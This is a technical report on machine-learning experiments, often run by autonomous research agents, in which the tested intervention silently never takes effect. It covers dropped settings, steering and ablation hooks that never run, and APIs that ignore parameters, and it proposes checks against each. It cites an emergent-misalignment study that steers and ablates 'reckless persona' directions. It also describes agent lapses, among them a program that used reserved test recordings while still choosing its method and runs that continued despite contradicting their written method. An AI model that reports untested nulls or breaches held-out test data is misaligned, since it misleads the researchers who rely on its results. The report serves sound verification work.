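# Experiments in which the tested intervention never takes effect

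## What it means for an intervention not to take effect

A machine-learning experiment usually runs the same program twice, once with an intervention and once without it as a baseline. The intervention is the change the experimenter wants to test, such as a new training setting or an edit to the model's internal activity. If the two scores are about equal, the experimenter has a null result, meaning no detectable difference between intervention and baseline. The scores can match because the intervention has no effect or because the program never carried it out. Machine-learning code can fail to carry out an intervention without any error message, so the experimenter may mistake the second case for the first.

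Suppose a researcher tests whether steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's internal activity, makes a language model more willing to admit that it doesn't know an answer. By mistake, the program loads the model twice, attaches the steering function to one copy and takes the answers from the other, so the function never runs. The model admits ignorance on 90 of 300 unanswerable questions (30%) in the baseline run and on 93 (31%) in the run meant to include steering. The difference is due to chance, because the model picks its words partly at random. The script finishes and the percentages are plausible, so the researcher doesn't notice the mistake and concludes that steering does not work for this behaviour. That conclusion might be true, but this experiment gives no evidence for it.

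### The parts of a model that interventions change

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads them, computes something and adds the result back on:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

The running total $h$ is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into logits, one raw score for each possible next token. The program turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies a model with 48 layers and a residual stream that holds 5,120 numbers per token. These numbers are temporary and are called activations, while the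 weights are the stored numbers that training sets.

Researchers usually change activations by attaching a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen part of the model runs, rather than rewriting the model. According to the reference page for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* in PyTorch, a widely used software library for building such models, the library calls the hook each time that part has computed its output, and any new value the hook returns replaces the output.

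Two common uses of a hook are steering and ablation. Nadaf used both on emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model trained on a narrow stream of bad advice to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf first found a small set of directions in the residual stream that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one. Steering pushes the stream along one of them:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, s\, \hat{u}$$

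Here $\hat{u}$ is a vector of length one, $s$ is the typical size of the residual stream at that layer, and $\alpha$ is the dose, the strength of the push. Ablation means removing something to see what it contributed. For a set of directions, the columns of a matrix $Q$, the hook subtracts whatever part of the stream lies along them:

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^{\top}h$$

Fine-tuning changes the weights instead, by training an existing model further on new data. Researchers often do this with a LoRA adapter, a pair of small trainable matrices $B$ and $A$ whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix $W$, so the model computes with $W + BA$. For a 5,120 by 5,120 weight matrix, an adapter of rank 16 trains about 164,000 numbers rather than 26 million.

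### From the request to the score

An intervention has to pass six links before it can show up in a results table.

1. **Requested.** A plan, a prompt or a command asks for it.
2. **Configured.** The running program holds the requested value. If it holds a default instead, the run is a second baseline under another name.
3. **Executed.** The code that performs the intervention runs. If it doesn't, the log may still print the correct setting, and the result is again a second baseline.
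4. **Applied at the intended place.** The code changes the numbers the researcher meant to change. If it changes others, or only some of them, the experiment has tested something else.
5. **Changes the model's output.** The logits differ, and so does the text. A break here means that the activations moved and the later layers absorbed the movement.
6. **Changes the measured score.** A break here leaves different answers with the same mark.

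A similar chain of conditions applies when software testers plant a bug to see whether their tests catch it. To catch it, a test must run the altered line, that line must change the program's state, and the changed state must affect an output that the test checks.

The second link can break even when the written plan is careful. *The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an autonomous research program meant to recognise songs at a band's live shows. An early version treated the first and last ninety seconds of each track as composed music whenever the real boundaries were missing. The written method for the second attempt ruled this out, but its first implementation used ninety seconds again, and later analyses reused the measurements cut at those points.

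The third link may fail because the tested system chooses not to take the necessary step. For example, an experimenter may give a coding agent a search tool to see whether it helps, but the agent may never call it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) concludes that the outcome of such a run cannot support a claim about retrieved information, however the run is labeled.

The fourth link can fail while the rest of the experiment appears to work normally. In *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) describe LoRA adapters attached to matrices that the model no longer used in its computation. Training ran normally and the model behaved as before. This is a silent bug, a programming error that raises no exception and leaves plausible output. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, and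 Jahan and colleagues report that more than a third of the symptoms of attention faults are silent or latent, about twice the rate for faults in older kinds of neural network.

A score taken on the finished answer can understate how much an intervention changed a model's output. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a hook pushed a model towards refusing questions that it normally answered wrongly. At the higher doses almost every answer opened with the wording of a refusal, but only about a third of the complete answers counted as refusals, because the rest went on to answer the question. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes steered models that break off partway through an answer and correct themselves, which never happened in 7,892 trials without steering. A score on the corrected answer would also understate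 the effect of the steering.

Sometimes the way a score is calculated hides an intervention's effect. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) used a score that counted only decisive answers, and the steering changed how many answers were decisive. Correcting for this changed one estimated effect from −0.040, which could have been mistaken for a null result, to −0.162.

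### Five experiments with the same results table

The invented result of 31% against 30% fits at least five different experiments.

| Case | What happened in the run | What the result tells about steering |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | The steering function never ran, so the computation was exactly the baseline's | Nothing; the extra point is chance variation |
| Partial intervention | Steering reached one question in ten and raised the rate there from 30% to 40% | Very little, until someone separates the steered questions from the rest |
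| Misplaced intervention | Steering ran on every question, at layer 40 instead of layer 20 | Something about layer 40 |
| Too weak | Steering ran at the right layer, at a fifth of the dose that changes behaviour | That this dose is not enough |
| True null | Steering ran as intended, at an adequate dose, and the score could have registered a change | That any effect is too small for this experiment to detect |

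Only the true null supports a conclusion about the hypothesis as the researcher stated it. A weak dose supports a narrower conclusion, and a partial or misplaced intervention can too, once the researcher knows what actually ran. The no-op supports no conclusion about the hypothesis, though it gives an accidental estimate of how much the baseline varies from run to run.

It is hard to tell an intervention that is too weak from one that has no effect, because a null result applies only to the dose tested. In Nadaf's steering runs, 0.0% of answers were misaligned at a dose of 0.10, 0.3% at 0.15, 5.6% at 0.20 and 45.4% at 0.30. A researcher who stopped at 0.15 would have had a null result even though the code worked. A dose that is too high can also hide the effect. At 0.50, the measured rate fell to 5.4% because fewer than one answer in twenty was still coherent enough to count.

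Zolfaghari (2026) met both problems in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. Zolfaghari steered models along a direction that separated versions trained on correct answers from versions trained on wrong ones. With one fixed strength, two of the seven runs showed an effect of exactly zero. The typical size of the activations ranged from about 29 in one model to 126 in another, so the same strength was a different dose in each. The exact zeros disappeared once Zolfaghari scaled the strength to each model, but the remaining changes were mostly small for a sample of 60 questions per condition and did not rise steadily with the dose. Many of the sampled answers had also collapsed into repetition. Zolfaghari drew no causal conclusion, which seems right, because the doses were large enough to break the text and the direction still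 has not had a clean test.

The dose problem also affects ablation. If the model hardly uses a direction, ablating it deletes almost nothing, even though the hook runs. This complicates one of Nadaf's controls. Ablating the reckless-speaker directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while ablating the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. A hook that never ran would have produced about the same rate as the random ablation. The program guarded against that by counting how often its hooks fired and rejecting any run where the count was zero. But the count doesn't measure how much the random ablation removed. Random directions carry far less of the residual stream than the chosen ones, and Nadaf did not run a control matched on that quantity.

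The best example of a credible null comes from the same study. In another pair of fine-tuning runs, Nadaf left the activations alone and removed the same directions from each update to the weights. The rate was 26.6% with the removal and 26.7% without it. This null is credible partly because the program logged how much of each update actually applied lay along those directions, which would have revealed a leak in the filter. A measurement like this, separate from the outcome, is called a manipulation check. In addition, a companion run that kept only the component along those directions ended at 11.5%, which shows that filtering updates in this way could change the score. The null covers only one model, with an adapter on only two kinds of weight matrix.

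### Why work by research agents is exposed

People also write silent bugs. Research agents are AI systems that write experiment code, run it and interpret the results with little human help. The argument for particular concern about them is based on how they work, not on a measured rate of interventions that never take effect.

The number of experiments is part of the problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks, and people stepped in mainly for logistics. If one intervention in fifty failed to take effect (an invented figure), three hundred experiments would include six such failures. A person who writes a hook by hand tends to read a few steered answers afterwards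 and may notice that they look just like the unsteered ones. This accidental check doesn't happen when agents run hundreds of experiments and nobody reads the answers.

Null results also influenced what these projects pursued. One agent dropped its planned headline finding after an early test came out null. Both agents had abandoned their most ambitious targets within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed course afterwards. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the premature rejections to small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, not to missing interventions. Still, an agent that abandons a hypothesis after a weak test has no obvious reason to question a null result from an intervention that did nothing, because both tests produce the same kind of number.

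An agent may also count a job as done without checking that the intervention took effect. The system in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) must finish its plan with a smoke test, a trial run of the full experiment command on real data and a real model. This test catches crashes but cannot show which component caused a result, which the paper leaves to the right comparisons. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), the stage that performs ablations repeats until it has enough results, and an ablation that changed nothing could count toward that total.

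Rerunning a calculation can reproduce an error without revealing it. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (Kim, 2026), sixteen agents searched a database for materials that store methane. All eight agents under enforced checks reran their final calculation from saved files, as did only one of the eight without enforcement. Yet fifteen of the sixteen named the same faulty database entry as the best material, and one checked agent reproduced the value for that entry almost exactly. A rerun would likewise fail to reveal an intervention that never took effect, because the same broken code would give the same null result.

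Finally, an agent writes an explanation for whatever number comes out. For 31% against 30%, it might suggest that the behaviour is spread over many layers, which is a reasonable explanation only if the function ran. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a system that kept testing its hypothesis even though its baseline scored 95% below established benchmarks, which made any comparison meaningless. Meiklejohn's program quickly produced reports that seemed to form a coherent account of the music, so Meiklejohn let it continue. One of those reports showed a clean separation between training and test recordings, but the code had put the same performances in both.

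## Checking that a setting reaches the code that runs

Many interventions begin as a setting, a named value that controls how the program runs. An agent writes the value in a configuration file, on the command line or at the top of a script, and several pieces of code then have to pass it to the line that uses it. If one of them fails to pass it on, the program usually uses a default and keeps running.

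Suppose an agent is testing whether more dropout helps a small model. Dropout switches off a random share of the model's internal values at each training step, which can keep the model from memorising its training data. The baseline uses a dropout rate of 0.1, and the agent requests 0.3.

### How code loses a value

The simplest mistake is to read the value from the command line and never pass it on:

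```python
parser.add_argument("--dropout", type=float, default=0.1)
args = parser.parse_args()
print("dropout:", args.dropout)      # prints 0.3
model = build_model(layers=12)       # builds with 0.1
```

The function `build_model` has its own default of 0.1, and this call does not override it. An agent that searches the log for the requested value will find 0.3.

A spelling mistake can have the same result:

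```python
def build_model(layers=12, dropout=0.1, **kwargs):
    ...

build_model(drop_out=0.3)
```

Python normally stops with an error when a call names an argument that the function doesn't have. The catch-all `**kwargs` prevents this error by collecting every unrecognised name. It is useful for tasks such as forwarding options to another function, but here it accepts `drop_out` and leaves `dropout` at 0.1. *AblateCell* (2026) tested agents on running ablations in other people's code for computational models of cells, and reports that general-purpose agents often used command-line arguments that did not exist. Those mistakes caused visible failures, but they might have led to a null result in a program with a catch-all argument.

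Defaults can also overwrite the file that was supposed to replace them:

```python
config = read_file("run.json")       # dropout: 0.3
config.update(DEFAULTS)              # dropout: 0.1
```

The programmer should have started from the defaults and updated them with the file. A less obvious version of this mistake affects ablations in particular:

```python
dropout = config.get("dropout") or 0.1
```

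Python treats zero as false, so a line like `dropout = dropout or 0.1` works for every number except zero. If an agent sets dropout to zero to see what it contributed, the run still trains with dropout at 0.1. A setting can also be lost when an interrupted run is resumed. In PyTorch, loading the saved state of the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the weights, also restores the old learning rate and overwrites any new rate set earlier.

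Sometimes the program has two copies of the same constant:

```python
# settings.py
DROPOUT = 0.3

# model.py
DROPOUT = 0.1                        # the model uses this one
```

And sometimes the program doesn't run the experiment at all, because it finds a saved result:

```python
key = (model_name, dataset_name)     # dropout is missing
if key in saved_scores:
    return saved_scores[key]
```

The key should contain everything that can change the score. Without dropout in it, the program returns the baseline's score under the intervention's name.

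Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, documents two settings that had no effect in a project where two language-model agents designed classifiers to detect collisions in dashcam video. The system ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days. Until a fix on 26 February, the program silently ignored the configured loss, the formula that scores the model's errors during training. Until a second fix the next day, it also always took a plain average over the video frames, even when the configuration specified attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each frame.

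The agents could choose among three losses and four ways of pooling, which were among the settings that made up 108,000 possible combinations. While neither the loss setting nor the pooling setting had any effect, those combinations amounted to only 9,000 different programs. The system's repair mechanism asked a language model to diagnose any experiment that failed at runtime. It attempted 64 repairs, and 52 succeeded the first time. But the two faulty settings never caused a crash, so they never triggered a repair, and people had to find them by debugging.

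The effect of the dead settings on the results is hard to isolate. The best score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.8478 before the fixes to 0.9245 after them, but two of the four fixes concerned evaluation faults, and the agents kept searching throughout. Li counts about 8,975 experiments affected by silent misconfigurations, but a wrong data split, which alone affected 8,730, probably accounts for most of them. It is clearer that the rising scores overstated the value of the agents' ideas, since by Li's analysis bug fixes drove most of the improvement over the full 27 days.

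### Parameters that an API drops

When a model runs on another company's servers, the experimenter cannot see the code that uses the setting. Programs reach such models through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns answers. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets code written for OpenAI's library call Anthropic's Claude models, and it warns that the layer silently ignores most unsupported fields. One of them is `reasoning_effort`, which controls how much an OpenAI model reasons before it answers:

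```python
for effort in ["low", "high"]:
    client.chat.completions.create(
        model="claude-opus-5-5", messages=question,
        reasoning_effort=effort)
```

The loop makes the same request twice when it runs through this layer. A researcher who compares the two sets of answers would find only chance differences and might conclude that extra reasoning doesn't help. The layer also ignores `seed`, which researchers use to make random choices repeatable.

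Other parameters work only within limits. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of tokens is, and the layer caps any value above 1 at 1. An experiment that compares temperatures of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 therefore runs one condition three times. Newer Claude models return an error for values below 1, so the researcher can see that something is wrong.

The same layer can put an intervention in the wrong place. It moves all system messages, which are instructions from the developer rather than the user, ahead of the conversation. If a researcher added a system message halfway through a long conversation to test whether a reminder keeps the model on task, the model would get the reminder at the start.

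Parallel's *openai compatibility* page describes an API that grounds its answers in web search. The API accepts a temperature setting but ignores it. It also drops unknown top-level fields, so a misspelt name is silently discarded, as it is with `**kwargs`. Grounding is automatic, so adding the plain web-search tool changes nothing. An experimenter who added the tool to measure the effect of search would have search in both conditions.

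A service that spreads requests over several companies, such as OpenRouter, may apply an intervention to only some of them. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, a company that doesn't support a parameter can still receive a request that uses it, and will ignore it. OpenRouter picks among the companies at random, sending more traffic to those with better price and performance. If, for example, 60% of requests reached a company that supported the setting, a true effect of ten percentage points would appear as six. Setting `require_parameters` to true restricts requests to companies that support every parameter in them, but the default is false. Even with the default, OpenRouter favours companies that support a few particular parameters, such as tools and the response format, but it ignores the parameter if no company supports it.

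Client libraries differ in how they handle an unsupported parameter. LiteLLM raises an error by default (*Drop Unsupported Params*), which is the right behaviour for an experiment. It also offers `drop_params=True`, which removes the parameter and sends the rest of the request. An agent trying to get a failing script to run might well set that option.

### A value that changed after the agent saved it

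A setting can also fail to reach the code that runs when the experiment's own code is correct. In an account published by O'Reilly, a developer left an agent running overnight on a rented graphics processor. The agent could edit one file, `train.py`, and each version trained for five minutes. The agent kept a change if it improved the score and otherwise restored the previous version using Git, a version-control program. Of 40 experiments, the agent kept nine and discarded 28, and three crashed. By morning, the validation loss (error on data held back from training) had fallen by 5.9%, and memory use had fallen from 44 to 17 gigabytes.

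Experiments 30 to 38 produced nothing worth keeping. The developer read the logs and found that a linter, a tool that checks code and can rewrite it automatically, had changed `SCALAR_LR` from 0.5 to 0.3 each time the agent saved the file. `SCALAR_LR` was one of the script's learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The agent compared versions of the file in Git but never checked the value the program used when it ran.

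If the agent tried a new value of `SCALAR_LR` and the linter replaced it, the experiment was a no-op. If the agent tried something else, such as a smaller model, that change did take effect, but at a learning rate the agent hadn't chosen. The agent may also have compared the result with a best score from before the linter interfered. If 0.3 was a worse rate than 0.5, a good idea could then lose the comparison because of the learning rate. A loop that keeps any improvement can also make the opposite error and keep a no-op that scored better by chance.

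The developer estimates the loss at about four hours of computing. Forty experiments of five minutes each take three hours and twenty minutes, so either the linter was active for most of the search or the estimate includes a lot of time between runs. The developer also believes that catching the linter would have improved the final result. That is plausible, but the account doesn't include a rerun at 0.5, and the last experiments in a search often bring little improvement.

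### A written rule that the code did not follow

In Meiklejohn's song-recognition project, the written method included a rule that the code did not implement. The detector for improvised passages from the program's first sustained run used fixed ninety-second windows and treated everything between them as improvisation. Meiklejohn had the program test the detector on 44 separate performances, 38 of which were long enough to use. Composed music often continued past the opening ninety seconds, and the detector repeatedly mistook changes within it for improvisation.

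The second notebook began on 30 April with a written method that called for choosing each song's boundaries from the music, but the code went back to the fixed windows. No check compared the code with the method, so the work continued. By the time Meiklejohn stopped it on 6 May, the fixed windows had been used in figures, two draft blog posts and listening exercises.

The same notebook had another rule that no code enforced. The rule reserved 25 recordings for a final test, and a label in a data file marked them, but the program opened 22 of them while it was still choosing its method.

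The project also shows how old results can get into new work. On 4 May Meiklejohn told the program to delete everything from the first notebook, and later removed the second from the project folder. An inventory on 17 May showed that 1,120 files generated by the two notebooks were still in shared storage outside that folder. A later notebook had already loaded 131 of them while calculating a cutoff. Removing them barely changed the cutoff, but in a test of new song boundaries, leftover files like these could have restored the old boundaries.

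Meiklejohn argues that a run should stop when its code contradicts its written method. For that to happen, the rule has to become something a program can test. A short check would have been enough here:

```python
openings = [boundary_used(song) for song in songs]
if len(set(openings)) == 1:
    raise ValueError("every song has the same boundary")
```

With ninety seconds for every song, this would have stopped the second notebook before it produced any measurements.

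### Five checks and what they miss

**Reject unknown keys.** Before anything else runs, the program can compare the names in the configuration with the names it knows:

```python
unknown = set(config) - ALLOWED
if unknown:
    raise ValueError(f"unknown settings: {unknown}")
```

This catches spelling mistakes and invented arguments, but not a correctly spelt setting that nothing uses, so both of Li's dead settings would have passed. The error must also be able to stop the run. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes an agent that used an outdated argument of LightGBM, a machine-learning library. The library raised an error, but the agent's code caught it and carried on. The agent then wrote nearly the same program 72 more times, and only two of its 74 attempts were valid. The invalid attempts counted as failures, but if the error handler had fallen back on the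 default settings, each would have returned a normal-looking score.

**Log the value where the program uses it.** The log line belongs inside the function that performs the operation, next to the operation itself:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    log_once("dropout in use:", self.p, self.training)
    return F.dropout(x, p=self.p, training=self.training)
```

In the dropout experiment, this line would show 0.1 whether the cause was a forgotten argument, an overriding default or a second constant. If a cached result replaced the run, the line would be missing. The same kind of log would have shown 0.3 in the linter case. Someone still has to compare the logged value with the requested one or, preferably, add code that does so and stops the run if they differ.

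A function can receive the right value and do nothing with it. For example, PyTorch's dropout has no effect when the model is in evaluation mode, so the line above also logs the mode. A value logged at the start can also change later in the run. With an API, the function that uses the setting runs on someone else's computer, so the experimenter can't log the value there. OpenRouter's *API Reference* describes a debug option that returns the request the service sent on, but it works only for answers streamed piece by piece, and the company that receives the request may still ignore a field.

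**Record which keys the program reads.** A small wrapper around the configuration can note each name that the code looks up:

```python
class Recorded(dict):
    used = set()
    def __getitem__(self, key):
        self.used.add(key)
        return super().__getitem__(key)
```

At the end of the run, the program lists the settings it never looked up. This would probably have exposed Li's dead settings in a single experiment. But a program can read a setting without using it. The forgotten command-line argument at the start of this section would count as read, because the program printed it. The wrapper also doesn't track constants in the code itself, such as `SCALAR_LR`. And this simple version misses lookups made with `config.get`, so it can report a working setting as unused.

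**A program can hash the file at launch.** A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit changes it. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), a comparison of two coding agents, recorded a hash of the dataset and the scoring program before any run began, which protects the measurement. Protecting the settings requires checking the training script as well, and the developer in the O'Reilly account plans to add such a check before every experiment.

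The timing matters. A hash taken after the linter's edit, with nothing to compare it to, is only an accurate record of the wrong file. The launch script should compare the file it is about to run with the version the agent committed to Git:

```python
saved = subprocess.check_output(["git", "show", "HEAD:train.py"])
if open("train.py", "rb").read() != saved:
    raise RuntimeError("train.py changed after the commit")
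```

For one small file, comparing the contents directly works as well as comparing hashes. If the linter edited the file before the commit, the two versions match and the check passes, so the agent must also confirm that the committed value is the one it meant to set. A matching file can still contain a setting that the code never uses, and settings can come from places the check doesn't cover, such as the command line or another file.

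**An extreme value should change the run.** This is the only one of the five checks that tests whether the setting affects the computation. The agent first runs the baseline twice for about ten training steps with the same random seed and confirms that the losses match. It then repeats the run with dropout at 0.99, which removes nearly all of the affected layers' output. If the losses still match the baseline, the setting has no effect and the real experiment shouldn't start.

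One of Li's dead settings shows how clear the result can be. Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the model already gets right:

$$\mathrm{FL}(p) = -\alpha\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, $\alpha$ is a weight for the type of example, and $\gamma$ is the setting. At $\gamma = 3$, the loss on an example with $p = 0.9$ is multiplied by a thousandth. At $\gamma = 100$, an untrained model that gives each answer a probability near one half has its loss multiplied by $0.5^{100}$, or about $10^{-30}$, so the reported loss should be practically zero from the first step. If it looks the same as at $\gamma = 3$, the setting isn't reaching the code that computes the loss. An experiment in that project took three to ten minutes, so the test would have taken little time.

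Some settings, such as the pooling method, have no extreme value to try. The agent can instead switch from mean to maximum pooling with the same seed and check that the losses differ. A nonsense name such as "banana" is a weaker test, because the program might reject the name when it checks the configuration and still never use the setting. An API's answers vary by chance, so the test needs an effect that chance can't produce. Many APIs accept a logit bias, an amount added to the raw score of a chosen token. A bias strong enough to ban every token for the word "the" should remove that word from the answers. If it keeps appearing, the service has dropped the parameter.

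Testing a setting with an absurd value can also give a false alarm. Anthropic's compatibility layer caps temperature at 1, so a value of 50 behaves like 1. On older models that accept lower values, the test would wrongly suggest that the temperature setting doesn't work.

More often the risk is that the test passes too easily. Dropout of 0.99 would do visible damage even if it reached only two of twelve layers, or if a bug halved every value. A test request through OpenRouter might go to a company that supports the parameter, while many of the real requests go to companies that don't. If the linter replaced only the exact value 0.5, a test with `SCALAR_LR` at 50 would have passed, but the next real experiment would still have run at 0.3. So the real runs also need to log the value in use.

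## Checking that a hook runs and that its change is used

Steering and ablation usually rely on a hook. The intervention takes effect only if PyTorch calls the hook while the model generates its answers and the later layers receive the edited activations. Either step can fail without an error, so a log with the right layer and dose doesn't show that the intervention happened.

### How PyTorch runs a hook

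PyTorch builds a model out of modules. Each module has a method called `forward` that does its computation, and a module can contain others. A transformer layer, for example, is a module with an attention module inside it. A researcher attaches a hook like this:

```python
layer = model.model.layers[20]
handle = layer.register_forward_hook(steer)
```

When the model's code runs `layer(x)`, Python calls the module's `__call__` method, which runs `forward` and then the hooks. Without the details, it looks like this:

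```python
def __call__(self, *inputs, **named_inputs):
    output = self.forward(*inputs, **named_inputs)
    for hook in self.hooks:
        changed = hook(self, inputs, output)
        if changed is not None:
            output = changed
    return output
```

PyTorch gives the hook the module, its inputs and its output. The inputs include only those passed by position, so a hook that needs an input passed by name must be registered with `with_kwargs=True`. The output is often a tensor, which is an array of numbers. A layer's tensor usually has three dimensions: the sequences in the batch, the tokens in each sequence and the numbers in each token's vector. If the hook returns nothing, the result is `None` and the model keeps the original output. Several hooks on one module run in the order they were attached, and each receives the output left by the one before. Calling `handle.remove()`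 detaches the hook.

### Three hooks that change nothing

**The hook doesn't return its edited copy.**

```python
def steer(module, inputs, output):
    output = output + dose * direction
```

The addition creates a new tensor, but the function doesn't return it, so the model keeps using the old one. Adding `return output` fixes this. The hook would also work without a return statement if it used `output += dose * direction`, because that line changes the existing tensor. An agent that rewrites that line as `output = output + dose * direction` can therefore switch off the intervention.

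**The model never calls the module with the hook.** Some modules only store weights that another module uses:

```python
class Attention(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        mixed = self.mix(x)
        return F.linear(mixed, self.out_proj.weight)

attention.out_proj.register_forward_hook(steer)   # never runs
```

`out_proj` appears when the researcher prints the model, and its weights affect the answer. But the attention module's `forward` uses those weights directly and never calls `out_proj`, so a hook on `out_proj` doesn't run. A user on PyTorch's forum had this problem with a vision transformer (*Issue with Registering Forward Hooks in a Transformer*), and the reply recommended hooking the whole attention module instead. That user wanted to record activations, and an empty record is easy to notice, but a steering hook that never runs is harder to detect because no expected output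 is missing.

Wrappers cause the same problem. Cyrilvallez (2026), in *[core] Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation*, describes image-and-text models that create a `CLIPTextModel` module, then extract and use only the module inside it. A hook on the outer module would not run.

**The code calls `forward` directly.** An agent that wants to stop halfway through a model might write its own loop over the layers:

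```python
for layer in model.model.layers[:25]:
    x = layer.forward(x)     # skips the hooks
```

Without hooks, the output matches that of `layer(x)`, so a test on the unmodified model won't expose the mistake.

### Hooks on compiled models

`torch.compile` speeds up a model by turning its Python code into an optimised program. The program depends on assumptions about the model, so PyTorch adds guards, which are quick checks that those assumptions still hold. If a guard fails, PyTorch recompiles the code.

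By default, PyTorch leaves out the guards on hooks. Constable (2023), in *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support*, a page last updated in January 2026, explains that this saves time at the cost of not noticing when a program changes a module's hooks after compilation. A common way to write a steering experiment does exactly that:

```python
fast = torch.compile(model)
baseline = score(fast)                    # compiles without the hook
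handle = layer.register_forward_hook(steer)
steered = score(fast)                     # may still run without it
```

Running the steered condition first doesn't help. The compiled program then includes the hook and may keep applying it after `handle.remove()`, which would make the "baseline" a second steered run. In either order, the two scores are about equal.

Setting `torch._dynamo.config.skip_nnmodule_hook_guards = False` restores the guards, but Constable warns that they slow the model down. The agent can also run each condition in a new process and attach the hook before calling `torch.compile`, the order PyTorch supports by default. For a small experiment, the simplest choice is not to compile.

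### When a layer returns a tensor instead of a tuple

Most researchers load open models with Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face. In older versions, a Llama layer returned a tuple, a Python container that holds several values, with the residual stream in first place. Hooks therefore edited `output[0]`:

```python
def steer(module, inputs, output):
    hidden = output[0]
    hidden += dose * direction
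```

Newer versions return the residual stream tensor for the whole batch instead of a tuple with that tensor as its first item. A hook that still takes the first item therefore steers only the first sequence in each batch, and it runs without an error.

Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that the change came in Transformers 4.54 for Llama and Qwen models and caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. The release notes for that version, copied at *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, support the date only indirectly. They describe a rewrite of how models handle optional outputs such as attention weights, but their list of breaking changes doesn't mention the new return type.

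*fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57* (sbhavani, 2026) gives a later version. It repairs an NVIDIA example that crashed because its custom Llama layer still returned a tuple. The old model code unpacked the tuple, but the new code passed it on as if it were a tensor. sbhavani tested the repair on 4.57.3, so the change was present by then but may have begun earlier. The type of `output` in the installed version is better evidence than either version number.

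The crash in the NVIDIA example was lucky because it exposed the problem. A hook that returns a tuple to the new code should fail in much the same way, but a hook that edits `output[0]` in place still runs without an error and changes only part of the data.

Suppose steering raises the rate at which a model admits ignorance from 30% to 46%, and the agent asks 400 questions in batches of eight. Only the first question in each batch gets the steering:

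| | Questions | Rate | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in the batch | 50 | 46% | 23 |
| Everything else | 350 | 30% | 105 |
| Total | 400 | 32% | 128 |

A true effect of 16 percentage points has become two. More generally, the measured effect is the true effect divided by the batch size:

$$16 \times \tfrac{1}{8} = 2$$

It would be one point with batches of 16 and the full 16 points with a batch size of one, where the first sequence is the whole batch. An agent that tries the hook on one prompt will therefore find that it works, and can easily miss the bug.

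If the agent saved the answers in order, it can look for the bug afterwards by comparing the first question in each batch with the rest. In this example the rates would be 46% and 30%, but 50 questions is a small group, so a weaker effect might not stand out.

Some hooks written for layers that returned a tuple edit the wrong numbers now that those layers return a tensor. With a tuple, `output[0][:, -1] = 0` zeroes the last token's vector in every sequence. With a tensor, the same line zeroes only the last number in each token's vector, and only in the first sequence. When each vector has thousands of numbers, zeroing one may have no visible effect.

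Research agents can pick up the old pattern of treating a layer's output as a tuple from their instructions. NNsight is a library for reading and editing activations, and its guide for AI agents zeroes the output of a GPT-2 layer with `output[0][:] = 0`, which assumes a tuple. The guide warns that many modules return tuples. *Skillshub nnsight*, a set of instructions for agents, uses `output[0]` on a Llama layer and presents it as the same code that works on GPT-2. In a version where the layer returns a tensor, `output[0]` reads only the first sequence.

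A hook can handle both cases and stop if it gets something else:

```python
def steer(module, inputs, output):
    is_tuple = isinstance(output, tuple)
    hidden = output[0] if is_tuple else output
    if hidden.ndim != 3:
        raise ValueError(f"unexpected shape {hidden.shape}")
    edited = hidden + dose * direction
    return (edited, *output[1:]) if is_tuple else edited
```

In Dumas's library, nnterp, `layers_output[5]` always refers to the tensor, whichever form the model returns. When nnterp loads a model, it also tests that outputs have the expected shapes and that interventions change the result. Dumas reports that these tests caught the Transformers change on the first day, but points out that they are sanity checks rather than guarantees. They also can't test a hook that the researcher writes separately.

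### Hooks and inference engines

Generating thousands of answers with Transformers is slow, so researchers often use an inference engine, a program built to run models quickly. A popular one is vLLM. An agent might compute a steering vector with Transformers and then switch to vLLM for the answers:

```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name)
model.model.layers[20].register_forward_hook(steer)

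engine = LLM(model=name)                  # loads another copy
answers = engine.generate(questions)
```

The hook is on `model`, but `engine` generates the answers. The two lines create separate copies of the model in memory, though the code looks reasonable because both load it by the same name. The invented example that opened the report contains the same mistake, which is easy to make when switching to an engine.

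Moving the hook into the engine takes more work. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in for reading and changing a model's internal activity, which vLLM itself doesn't support. Ordinary PyTorch hooks in the plug-in run only in eager mode, in which Python issues each operation as the model reaches it. For speed, vLLM normally records the operations as a CUDA graph and replays them on the graphics processor without rerunning the Python code, so a hook added after the recording doesn't run during replay. The plug-in's default method builds the steering into the graph, so it runs on every replay.

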